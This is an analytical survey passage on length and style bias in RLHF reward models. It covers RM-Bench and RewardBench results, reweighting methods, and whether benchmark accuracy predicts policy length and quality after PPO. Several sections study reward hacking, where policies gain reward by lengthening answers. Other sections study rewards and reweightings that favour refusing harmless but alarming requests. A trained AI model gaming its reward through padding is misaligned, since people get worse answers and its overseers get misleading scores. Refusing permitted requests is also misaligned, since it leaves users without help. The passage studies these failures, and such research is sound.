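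Their "length" set tests whether a reward model can follow an explicit length instruction. Each pair contains two rewrites of the same good answer, and the prompt sets a limit that only one meets, such as "using 150 words or less". The ordinary models scored about 50%. A model that ignored the instruction and always preferred the longer answer would also score 50% if the set had equal numbers of maximum and minimum limits, so this result is compatible with a strong length bias.

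When Cai and colleagues trained models directly on prompts with length limits, accuracy rose on the length set but fell on the quality set. Their method instead compares the same answer under two prompts, one with a length limit and one without. Adding the limit should lower the score of an answer that breaks it and raise the score of one that meets it. Because the answer is identical in both cases, the pair matches exactly in length, and the model has to use the prompt to rank the two correctly.

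Adding these comparisons to the ordinary training data raised each model's accuracy on the quality set by 10 to 17 points, to between 69.6% and 73.1%. Adding only one of the two kinds of comparison left accuracy near its original level. The gain could come from less length bias, greater sensitivity to the prompt, or both. Cai and colleagues have separate evidence that length bias fell. When they rewrote good answers at three lengths, the new models' rewards changed less with length than the ordinary models' rewards did.

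## Benchmark subsets where the longer answer is worse

A reward model can't rank a pair correctly by favoring long text when the better answer is shorter. Several benchmarks contain subsets of such pairs, and researchers often treat accuracy on them as a measure of length bias. That accuracy also depends on how much longer the worse answer is and how obvious its error is, and a model can score well because it is biased toward short answers.

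### Nine comparisons for each prompt

In many earlier benchmarks, a strong language model wrote the better answer and a weak one wrote the worse answer, so a reward model could succeed by recognizing the strong model's style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, avoided this for most of their 1,327 prompts by having GPT-4o write both answers. They obtained the wrong answers differently in each domain:

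- In chat (129 prompts), GPT-4o inserted a factual error into its own correct answer after seeing 23 examples of corrupted sentences. People then checked both versions.
- In mathematics (529) and code (228), GPT-4o answered each question several times. Known solutions and unit tests identified one correct and one incorrect attempt.
- In safety (441), the wrong answer either refuses a harmless request that sounds alarming or complies with a harmful one. An uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers.

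GPT-4o's original answers are detailed and use Markdown, a markup for headings, bold text and lists. GPT-4o rewrote each one as plain text, then summarized the plain version. This gives three correct and three incorrect answers to every prompt, and therefore nine comparisons:

- Easy accuracy covers the three in which the correct answer has the longer or more formatted style.
- Normal accuracy covers the three in which both answers have the same style.
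- Hard accuracy covers the three in which the incorrect answer has the longer or more formatted style.

The error in the longer answer can be a single word. URM-LLaMa-3-8B, one of the reward models in the study, gives 4.48 to a correct answer explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowers the reward by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a seven-word clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raises its reward by 0.19, to 4.66.

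### What a token counter would score

A scorer that ignores the text and always rates the longer answer higher would get 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard, as long as the more elaborate style is always longer. On Normal it would get about 50%, because the two answers have similar lengths. It might do worse in chat, where the detailed wrong answers are on average 55 to 66 tokens longer than the correct ones in the same style. A scorer that always rates the shorter answer higher would have the opposite results on Easy and Hard. Both scorers would average about 50% over the three splits, the same as guessing.

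Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its Hard accuracy of 46.6% was below chance. A Tülu reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena came closest to scoring responses by length alone.

| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the longer answer | 100% | about 50% | 0% | about 50% |
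| Always prefers the shorter answer | 0% | about 50% | 100% | about 50% |
| Tülu 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena (2024) | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% | 52.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

The last row is the best result in a comparison by the developers of the Skywork V2 series, which *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reproduces. The developers trained that model on 40 million preference pairs. The same model can score differently in the two comparisons. For example, InternLM2-20B-Reward has a Hard accuracy of 50.7% in the 2024 results and 62.8% in the later ones. But the rise from 46.6% to 93.5% is far too large for such differences to explain, so the claim that leading reward models do worse than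 chance on Hard is out of date.

A model with high Hard accuracy can still have a length bias on other text. The standard version of the same V2 model, without the "40M", has a Hard accuracy of 86.5%. This version, which Fein and colleagues call Skywork-Llama-8B, gave lower rewards to verbose solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Its Easy accuracy on RM-Bench is 97.0%, 10.5 points above its Hard accuracy, so it still tends to score the more elaborate style higher on these prompts.

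### The length gap sets the difficulty

The toy reward from earlier gives 2 points for a correct answer and 0.01 points per token, so it ranks a pair correctly only if the wrong answer is less than 200 tokens longer than the correct one. In RM-Bench's chat domain, concise correct answers average 40 tokens and detailed wrong answers average 406. At those lengths the rewards are 2.4 and 4.06, so the wrong answer ranks higher. In the code domain, the averages are 503 and 623 tokens and the rewards are 7.03 and 6.23, so the correct answer ranks higher.

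The average length gaps for all the Hard comparisons are below, in tokens. The last column assumes that every pair has the average lengths.

| Domain | Concise correct, detailed wrong | Concise correct, Markdown wrong | Detailed correct, Markdown wrong | Toy reward's Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 366 | 449 | 138 | 33% |
| Safety | 158 | 413 | 266 | 33% |
| Mathematics | 185 | 401 | 220 | 33% |
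| Code | 120 | 155 | 30 | 100% |

The toy reward model has the same length bias in all four domains, but its Hard accuracy is three times as high in code as in the others. That accuracy averages 50% across the domains, which again looks like guessing, although its Easy and Normal accuracy are both 100%. The same reward model would get a better Hard score on a benchmark with shorter detailed answers.

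In code, some length gaps are so small that the more elaborate answer may not always be longer. Detailed correct answers average 628 tokens, and wrong answers with Markdown average 658. If individual pairs vary by more than this 30-token gap, a scorer that always prefers the longer answer would get some of these Hard comparisons right by accident.

### Why Skywork was weakest in mathematics and code

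The 2024 Skywork model's Hard accuracy was lower in mathematics and code than in chat. If length gaps alone set the difficulty, its accuracy should have been highest in code and lowest in chat.

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard | Fall from Normal to Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% | 46.1 points |
| Mathematics | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% | 37.5 points |
| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% | 26.2 points |
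| Safety | 97.7% | 96.1% | 93.4% | 2.7 points |

This may be because the model could barely detect the errors in code. In the Normal column, where both answers had the same style, it picked the correct program only 56.9% of the time, so even a modest preference for style could easily outweigh its weak preference for correctness. Of the first three domains, code had the smallest drop in accuracy from Normal to Hard, as the length gaps would lead us to expect, but its Normal accuracy was already much lower.

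The errors in code can be hard to see. One prompt asks for a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer and rounds halves away from zero. The wrong answer is short, readable and correct for almost every input, but it uses Python's built-in rounding, which turns 14.5 into 14 instead of 15.

Suppose the toy reward gives only 0.5 points for avoiding such a bug. The correct 503-token program then scores 0.5 + 5.03 = 5.53, and the wrong 623-token program still scores 6.23. The break-even gap drops from 200 tokens to 50, although the reward per token is unchanged. In a real model, small differences in wording would also reverse many 0.5-point leads between programs of equal length, bringing Normal accuracy down toward 50%.

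Liu and colleagues interpret Hard accuracy below Normal accuracy as a sign of serious style bias. The comparison between the two splits supports this, but a low Hard score alone doesn't, because it can result from either a strong preference for style or a weak ability to detect errors. Reporting the drop from Normal to Hard alongside Normal accuracy helps separate the two causes.

The safety subset raises the Skywork model's average Hard accuracy from 31.0% to 46.6%. A refusal and a list of instructions for robbing a bank differ in almost every sentence, so the model scored the right answer higher whatever the style of the two responses.

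A model's style preference can also differ between domains. In mathematics, InternLM2-20B-Reward had an accuracy of 64.9% on Easy, 68.2% on Normal and 67.4% on Hard, which suggests almost no net preference for longer or more formatted solutions. In chat, its accuracy was 92.4% on Easy and 23.7% on Hard, a very strong bias that a test on mathematics alone would have missed.

### Markdown varies together with length

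RM-Bench measures a preference for style, and length is only one part of style. Only one of the three Hard comparisons avoids Markdown. It pairs a concise correct answer with a detailed wrong answer in plain text. Another pairs the concise correct answer with a detailed wrong answer in Markdown. The third compares two detailed answers and is meant to vary only the formatting, but it also varies length. The Markdown versions of the correct answers are longer than the plain versions by 72 tokens in chat, 36 in code, 213 in safety and 220 in mathematics.

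Markup symbols can't account for all of this. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to remove the Markdown without changing the content, but in the published Schrödinger example, GPT-4o also shortened the answer. The Markdown version describes the Geiger counter, the poison and the hammer, and the plain version omits them. Reber and colleagues found the same kind of unwanted change when they asked GPT-4o to adjust only length.

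Summarizing could also remove the sentence containing the error from a wrong answer, or a necessary step from a correct solution. People and programs did their checks before the summarizing, when the researchers selected the original answers.

Anyone measuring length rather than style should therefore separately report the comparison between concise correct answers and detailed wrong ones. Liu and colleagues do this in one analysis of trained policies. An even cleaner comparison would use plain text for both answers, keep the same facts in each, and pad the wrong one by a known amount.

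### A preference for short answers raises the score

SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had a Hard accuracy of 69.4% in 2024, almost 23 points above the Skywork model's, but an Easy accuracy of only 57.5%. The higher score on Hard suggests that SOLAR preferred plain or short answers, which raises accuracy on Hard and lowers it on Easy. It was not better than Skywork at detecting errors, since its Normal accuracy was 67.6% and Skywork's was 74.7%.

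Other models showed the same pattern as SOLAR. The three models with the highest Hard accuracy in the 2024 results (69.6%, 69.4% and 59.2%) all scored lower on Easy than on Hard. Ranking by Hard accuracy alone would have put models biased against elaborate answers at the top.

On harmful prompts, SOLAR preferred the refusal 95.7% of the time when the refusal had the plainer style, but only 46.7% when it had the more elaborate one. A policy trained on such a reward might learn to refuse curtly, or to comply with a short answer when a refusal would be longer.

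A preference for short answers can also come from the way a score is calculated. SOLAR and several other models in the study are chat models trained with DPO, which uses no separate reward model. Researchers can still extract a reward from the probabilities that the trained model π and its reference model π_ref assign to a response:

reward = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x),

leaving out a constant factor and a term that depends only on the prompt. When no reference model is available, Liu and colleagues drop the second term. The reward is then a sum of log-probabilities, one for each token. None of these is above zero, so adding a token can never raise the score and will normally lower it.

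Four Tülu models scored this way had average accuracies between 44.6% and 54.4%, compared with 57.5% to 62.1% when the reference model was included. The lower range is close to the 50% that a pure preference for short answers would produce, but the averages alone aren't enough to confirm that cause. The main results use reference models, so SOLAR's preference probably has a different cause.

### The adversarial pairs in RewardBench

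*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, whose Chat Hard section has 456 pairs. Most of them come from LLMBar, a dataset designed to fool language models that act as judges.

| Subset | Pairs | How the pairs were made |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar Natural | 100 | ordinary chat comparisons |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | the worse answer responds to a similar prompt |
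| LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | the worse answer responds to a similar prompt written by GPT-4 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4 writes an unhelpful answer |
| LLMBar Manual | 46 | people write or select the pair |
| MT-Bench Hard | 37 | the better answer has a rating of 7 or 8 and the worse one 5 or 6 |

In many of the adversarial pairs, the worse answer is polished but answers the wrong question. A reward model that scores only fluency and thoroughness does not penalize this error. The MT-Bench pairs are hard because the two answers have similar ratings, whereas the easy MT-Bench pairs in another section compare answers rated 10 and 1.

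The leading models of early 2024 did much worse on Chat Hard than on ordinary chat, where the better answer usually came from a stronger language model. FsfairX scored 99.4% on ordinary chat but 65.1% on Chat Hard, and Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9% and 57.2%. ArmoRM had the best Chat Hard score among the 20 models in the main results, at 76.8%.

These drops are weaker evidence of length bias than RM-Bench's Hard split. The LLMBar pairs test whether a model's scores reflect what the prompt asked, and the worse answer is not necessarily longer. Cai and colleagues found that some reward models' scores barely change when someone swaps the prompt for an unrelated one. Such a model would do badly on these pairs even if length had no effect on its scores.

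SOLAR's results still suggest that style has some influence. It had the second-highest Chat Hard score of the 20 models, 68.6%, and the lowest score on ordinary chat, 81.6%. This matches its results on RM-Bench, where it did better when the worse answer looked more impressive. Breaking Chat Hard down by which answer is longer would show how much of the pattern comes from length.

### Splitting ordinary test pairs by length

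An existing test set can be split by whether the chosen or the rejected answer is longer, so this breakdown needs no new data. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) splits a test set of about 5,000 human-labelled dialogue pairs this way. The chosen answer is longer in 58% of them. Always picking the longer answer would give 100% accuracy on those pairs, 0% on the pairs where the rejected answer is longer, and about 58% overall. An ordinary reward model built on Gemma 2 9B reached 66.4% overall, only about 8 points more.

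Bu and colleagues made the same division on WebGPT. Their pairs with a longer chosen answer test for the opposite bias, where a model has learned to score long answers too low. Balancing the training data more than doubled the failure rate on these pairs, and Odin also more than doubled it, from 19.5% to 45.1%.

The table shows all results converted to accuracy. The last column is the unweighted average of the two groups, so a model gains no advantage from favoring whichever answer is more often chosen.

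| Study and reward model | Longer answer chosen | Shorter answer chosen | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token counter | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemma: ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 64.2% |
| Gemma: Odin | 76.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
| Gemma: fitted length curve | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen: ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.8% |
| Qwen: fitted length curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.7% |
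| Bu and colleagues: ordinary | 80.6% | 35.8% | 58.2% |
| Length-balanced data | 55.7% | 62.8% | 59.2% |
| Odin | 54.9% | 61.0% | 57.9% |
| Adaptive length weight | 69.5% | 53.5% | 61.5% |

On WebGPT, balancing the data and using Odin changed the average by about a point or less, so the corrections mostly moved errors from one group to the other. The improvement on Gemma is more convincing, because accuracy rose more in one group (18.8 points) than it fell in the other (11.8 points).

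Zhao and colleagues start with an ordinary reward model. They then train a small second network to predict the reward from length alone, which gives a curve of reward against length. Finally, they train the two models in turns: the small network updates the curve, and the reward model learns to predict the human labels while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve. They interpret the lower accuracy on pairs with a longer chosen answer as the loss of a shortcut. That is reasonable for Gemma, but equal accuracy on pairs with longer and shorter chosen answers is the right target only if both groups are equally difficult and have equally reliable human labels.

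In the fitted curve, rewards rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. If other reward models behave similarly, RM-Bench's chat comparisons, which often go from about 40 tokens to about 400, cover the steep part of the curve. The code comparisons start at about 500 tokens, where extra length would have little effect. That would strengthen the case that Skywork's low Hard accuracy in code came from undetected bugs and formatting rather than from length. But the curve comes from models trained on short dialogues, so it may not apply to programs.

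Bu and colleagues designed their own model to give length a different weight for each prompt:

reward = quality(x, y) + w(x) × length score(x, y).

The weight w depends only on the prompt. This model had the highest average of the four on WebGPT, but it failed on 30.5% of the pairs where the chosen answer was longer, compared with 19.5% for the ordinary model.

To check whether the weight was sensible, they took questions from four online forums and made two versions of each answer pair. In one version they lengthened the chosen answer and shortened the rejected one, and in the other they did the reverse. The "length effect" is the absolute difference in accuracy between the two versions, much like the gap between Easy and Hard on RM-Bench. It was consistently high for the ordinary model and lower for Odin. For the adaptive model, it tracked how strongly human ratings correlated with length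 in each forum. This is a useful check that the correction did not treat every topic alike. But the absolute value hides the direction of the preference, so a model that strongly preferred short answers would get the same length effect as one that strongly preferred long ones.

### When the longer answer is usually better

In some benchmarks, the better answer tends to be longer. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on responses of at least 200 tokens, and the chosen responses are longer on average than the rejected ones in all five subsets. In four of the subsets, the model has to score one chosen response above three rejected ones.

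| Subset | Chosen, average tokens | Rejected, average tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 1,463 | 1,013 | +44% |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 995 | 640 | +55% |
| Chat | 2,286 | 1,719 | +33% |
| Writing | 2,779 | 2,090 | +33% |
| Reasoning | 6,182 | 5,878 | +5% |

The researchers argue that this need not be a bias, because detail matters in long-form writing and longer responses often contain more useful information. The argument is harder to assess because language models produced the labels in the first four subsets. GPT-4o wrote the marking criteria and scored the responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed each choice. Soumik found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often preferred answers that added only padding, so it may have approved some chosen responses partly for their length.

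In the reasoning subset, labels depend on whether the final answer is correct, and the chosen responses are only 5% longer than the rejected ones. The large length advantage appears only where language models decided the labels, but the tasks differ too much for this to prove that the judges were biased.

That advantage could help a reward model with a moderate preference for length and hurt one that penalizes length. Average lengths don't show how often the chosen response is the longest of the four, so they aren't enough to calculate a token counter's exact score. That score would be easy to calculate from the individual responses and would be a more informative baseline than the 25% expected from guessing. Reporting accuracy separately for prompts where the chosen response is not the longest would provide the missing counterpart to Hard accuracy.

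### Raising Hard accuracy by training against length

If Hard accuracy favors models that penalize long answers, training a model to penalize them should raise it. Wang and colleagues ran this experiment as a baseline for a more selective method. Both approaches train a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B with the same 74,508 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, but adjust how much each pair counts.

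The selective method, called patterning, works in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, then sample many versions of it with slightly different internal parameters.
2. For each training pair, check whether the versions with a lower loss on that pair also have a lower loss on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard splits.
3. Calculate weights that should make the loss higher on Easy and lower on Hard.
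4. Train a new reward model with those weights. If a weight is negative, swap the pair's chosen and rejected labels and use the weight's absolute value.

The length-only baseline replaces the second and third steps with a formula. Let z be the number of words by which the chosen answer exceeds the rejected one, measured in standard deviations from the average difference. For pairs with z between −1 and 1,

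weight = 0.966 − 2.47z,

and all other pairs have a weight of 1. The constants give the formula a scale based on the patterning weights. A pair with z = −1 counts more than three times as much as usual. Above z = 0.39 the weight is negative, so under the labelling rule in the fourth step, many pairs would teach the model that the chosen answer was the worse one.

| Training weights, single run | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
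|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The length-only weights raised Hard accuracy by 30 points, more than twice as much as patterning, so this model would rank first of the three on Hard accuracy alone. It was the worst of the three overall. Easy accuracy fell by 41.3 points, and the average over the three RM-Bench splits fell from 66.5% to 61.7%. The model also lost 9.4 points on RewardBench 2, so the damage extended beyond the benchmark whose style differences inspired the test.

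The experiment shows that a large gain in Hard accuracy can accompany worse judgement overall. Reweighting by length could still work, since Wang and colleagues point out that they did not tune the baseline and that a gentler formula might give a better balance.

Patterning itself mostly shifted accuracy from Easy to Hard. Over five runs, Hard rose by 14.2 points, Easy fell by 14.0, and overall accuracy on RM-Bench barely changed. The researchers used RM-Bench to set the weights and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test.

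The effect varied sharply by domain. Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% in chat and from 21.4% to 35.2% in mathematics, but only from 29.1% to 29.4% in code. The patterning weights were related to length, and among answers of similar length they were hardly related to formatting. Because the correction was mainly based on length, it helped most in chat, where the plain-text length gap is widest. It barely changed the style preference in code, which may depend on formatting or on explanations around the program.

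The most serious side effect was on harmless requests that sound alarming. When the helpful answer had the more elaborate style, the ordinary model preferred it to a refusal 96.3% of the time, but the patterned model did so only 52.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was chosen over a short refusal. Patterning had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27 and swapped the labels of 27% of them. Setting their weights back to 1 raised the 52.2% figure to 83.0% without lowering overall Hard accuracy. On the same harmless requests, the original patterning had raised Hard accuracy from 74.9% to 89.1%, so anyone looking only at the Hard score would have mistaken the new tendency to favor refusals for an improvement.

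## Do the measures predict what happens in training?

Developers test reward models to choose one before an expensive training run. A low length bias on controlled pairs helps them only if it predicts something about the trained policy. Two outcomes matter and are easy to confuse: the policy's average quality, usually measured by a score on a set of tasks or a win rate against another model, and how much longer its answers become during training.

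Answer length and quality can change independently. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes RLHF runs on Qwen3-8B, an open language model. The model's average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user questions, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a training algorithm that takes length into account, the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while the average answer grew by only 7 tokens. Length exploitation means gaining reward by changing length without a matching gain in quality, so a researcher has to measure both length and quality to detect it.

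### How much of the reward gain came with length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual RLHF algorithm, to train 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama against their WebGPT, Stack and RLCD reward models. Answers became longer in all three settings.

To find out how much of the increase in reward came with longer answers, they sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. Suppose eight of ten answers start in a short band with an average reward of 1, and two start in a long band with an average of 2. After training, two are in the short band with an average of 1.1, and eight are in the long band with an average of 2.1. The overall average rises by 0.7, from 1.2 to 1.9, but the average within each band rises by only 0.1. The other 0.6 comes from answers moving to the longer band.

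| Dataset | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reward gain | Gain within length bands | Share within bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

Stack may have the highest share because its answers were already close to the length limit, which left the policy little room to gain reward by writing more. The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training fell in the same length bands. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the policies closer to their starting point. The shares were then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD, so most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD still came with longer answers. Those answers may also contain more useful detail, so the gain isn't necessarily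 all from padding.

### A reward made of length alone

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores the words of the answer:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target length: 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward is highest when the answer has exactly L tokens. For comparison, they also sampled eight answers from the starting policy and kept the longest. Language models standing in for human judges compared the results with the starting policy's answers on 500 prompts per dataset.

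| Method | WebGPT: tokens, win rate | Stack: tokens, win rate | RLCD: tokens, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| Length-only reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight samples | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

Each win rate has a 95% interval of about ±4 points, so the learned reward did not measurably beat the length formula on any dataset. On WebGPT, the learned reward also produced answers almost twice as long, with about the same win rate.

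The last row is evidence that the judges weren't choosing answers on length alone. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight samples was longer than the answer from length-only training but won less often, so training toward a length target must have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the policy had to reach the target by being more descriptive. Win rates on WebGPT and RLCD were lower without the penalty, which fits this explanation.

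These are old results from small policies and weak reward models. They show that a policy can get most of its reward gain by writing longer responses, and that a rising win rate is poor evidence that the policy learned anything more from the reward model.

### Correlation with length as a predictor

The same study could serve as a small test of prediction, because Singhal and colleagues trained several reward models on each dataset, measured the within-prompt correlation of each, and trained a policy against most of them. One variant used length-balanced data. Another added pairs in which the rejected answer came from a different prompt, and a third used only the examples on which an earlier reward model had low confidence.

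| Dataset and starting length | Reward model | Within-prompt correlation | Tokens after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, 100 | ordinary | 0.72 | 230 |
| | low-confidence examples | 0.67 | 141 |
| | mismatched prompts added | 0.35 | 139 |
| Stack, 203 | ordinary | 0.55 | 257 |
| | mismatched prompts added | 0.37 | 256 |
| | low-confidence examples | 0.31 | 244 |
| | length-balanced | −0.09 | 148 |
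| RLCD, 59 | ordinary | 0.67 | 94 |
| | length-balanced | 0.62 | 82 |
| | low-confidence examples | 0.57 | 97 |
| | mismatched prompts added | 0.43 | 112 |

The only reward model in the table without a positive correlation was also the only one that made answers shorter. On Stack, judges preferred these shorter answers to the ordinary policy's answers 57% of the time, so shorter answers can also be better. Among the reward models with positive correlations, the size of the correlation was a poor predictor of answer length. On WebGPT, when the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.35, the final length changed by 2 tokens, and on RLCD the reward model with the lowest correlation led to the longest answers.

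Training settings also affected the final length. With the ordinary WebGPT reward model, the stronger KL penalty reduced it from 230 tokens to 120, and rescaling the rewards during training reduced it to 128. The answers from the rescaled run won 49% of comparisons with the 230-token answers, so the additional 100 tokens barely improved the answers. No measurement of the reward model alone could have predicted both the 230-token and 120-token results.

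### Four reward models and their policies

Liu and colleagues tested whether RM-Bench scores predict anything about trained policies. They used four reward models from the Tülu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different preference dataset, and the four policies trained against them with PPO under the same settings.

A policy's style-control score is the relative change in its Arena-Hard-Auto result when the benchmark adjusts for length and Markdown. The more a policy's result depends on style, the more it drops after the adjustment and the lower its score. Hard accuracy is a reward model's accuracy on pairs where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Reward models with higher Hard accuracy in chat tended to produce policies with higher style-control scores.

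Liu and colleagues call this improvement significant, but their chart has only four points. Two unrelated rankings of four items would match exactly by chance one time in 24. The reward models were also trained on different datasets, which may have affected the policies independently of Hard accuracy.

RM-Bench scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with the policies' results in mathematics, code and safety. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would appear about 7% of the time if there were no relationship. For the original RewardBench, the correlation was 0.21 and the p-value was 0.51.

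Both p-values fit a calculation with 12 points, one for each combination of four reward models and three task areas. But the three points from each reward model are not independent, because they depend on the same training data. If only the four reward models count as independent, a correlation of 0.55 has a p-value of 0.45. Even with 12 independent points, the 95% intervals would run from −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench, which overlap too much to show which benchmark predicts better.

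The researchers used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code, because programs usually share one style. That reason is sensible, but choosing a metric for each task also gives more chances to find a good fit, which adds some doubt about the relationship. The researchers also warn that it may not hold for other base models, algorithms or settings.

Reward models with higher RM-Bench scores also gave larger best-of-N gains on programming and mathematics problems. Like the results for the three task areas, this is evidence about quality but not about length, because a policy can solve the same number of problems with answers of 200 tokens or 600.

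### Strong prediction for selection, weak prediction for training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison. It used each of 113 reward models to choose among the same 16 answers to each prompt, all generated by a Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and scored the chosen answers on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and best-of-N result was 0.87, which is too strong across this many reward models to be plausibly due to chance.

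The results were different with PPO. The researchers trained the same Tülu model against 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO scored 60.3. The best-of-N and PPO columns in the table below are averages over different tasks, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench average | Best-of-N result | PPO result |
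|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own lineage | 49.8–68.5 | 65.9–69.1 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three from the same lineage, deliberately bad | 6.1–41.4 | 33.1–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 70.1–71.2 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two from the same lineage, trained only on Skywork data | 65.8–67.1 | 66.1–67.3 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

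Eight of the first nine reward models scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2, but their policies all finished between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from the reward model that scored 55.5. The remaining reward model scored 49.8, and its policy finished at 60.2.

The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.88 across these nine reward models and the three bad ones, which were trained on preference data with flipped labels. Across the nine alone, it is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero in such a small group. A developer can therefore use the benchmark to detect a very bad reward model, but it could not rank the reasonable ones.

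The reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and the strongest best-of-N results, but their policies gained at most 2.3 points over the starting policy. The highest scorer, at 72.6, produced a policy that scored 54.5. Malik and colleagues attribute these weak results to a mismatch in lineage, since the reward models and the policy started from differently trained versions of Llama. The loss was smaller when the reward model had the right lineage but was trained on prompts unlike those in the PPO run. The losses persisted when the mismatched runs were repeated with a weaker KL penalty.

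RM-Bench's average score would not have helped with this choice. It was 70.1 to 71.2 for the three mismatched models, higher than for any of the nine that worked well. The average covers all three splits, though, so the pattern might be different for Hard accuracy alone.

The PPO results also provide little information about length, because Malik and colleagues report average task scores for the best checkpoint from each set of runs. If a policy did well at first and then began to write longer and longer answers, selecting the earlier checkpoint would hide the later failure. Selecting the best checkpoint is reasonable for someone who wants the best available policy, but it removes the cases needed to study length exploitation.

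*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, so the pattern is not limited to one benchmark. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to different policies. How well accuracy predicted policy performance depended heavily on how the researchers measured accuracy.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Accuracy may predict training results poorly because a reward model can rank a pair correctly by relying on an irrelevant feature. A policy trained against that model would learn to produce the feature. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with generative judges, which are language models that write out a comparison of two answers before giving a verdict. In training, the policy received a reward of +1 if the judge preferred its answer to a reference answer and −1 otherwise.

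Two of the judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written comments, where they agreed with 74.7% and 74.1% of the labels. Rewards rose steadily during training with both judges, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside benchmarks while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

The judges' written reasons differed more than their verdicts. In the paper's example, a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone upset about a presentation that went badly, but praises the reply's bullet points. Gemini 3 Pro, another language model, checked whether each judge's reasons matched reference reasons. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that didn't match, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

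The fidelity score is the share of all pairs in which both the verdict and the reasons are right. On HelpSteer3, its correlation with the average quality of the trained policies was 0.947, compared with 0.366 for label accuracy. The gap was similar on two other datasets.

These correlations are based on seven judges, and much of the contrast between them comes from RRM-32B. Without it, the HelpSteer3 correlations are 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for label accuracy. RRM-32B belongs in the analysis because developers would want to foresee a failure like this, but one failure is weak evidence for a general rule. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons, so fidelity partly measures agreement with Gemini.

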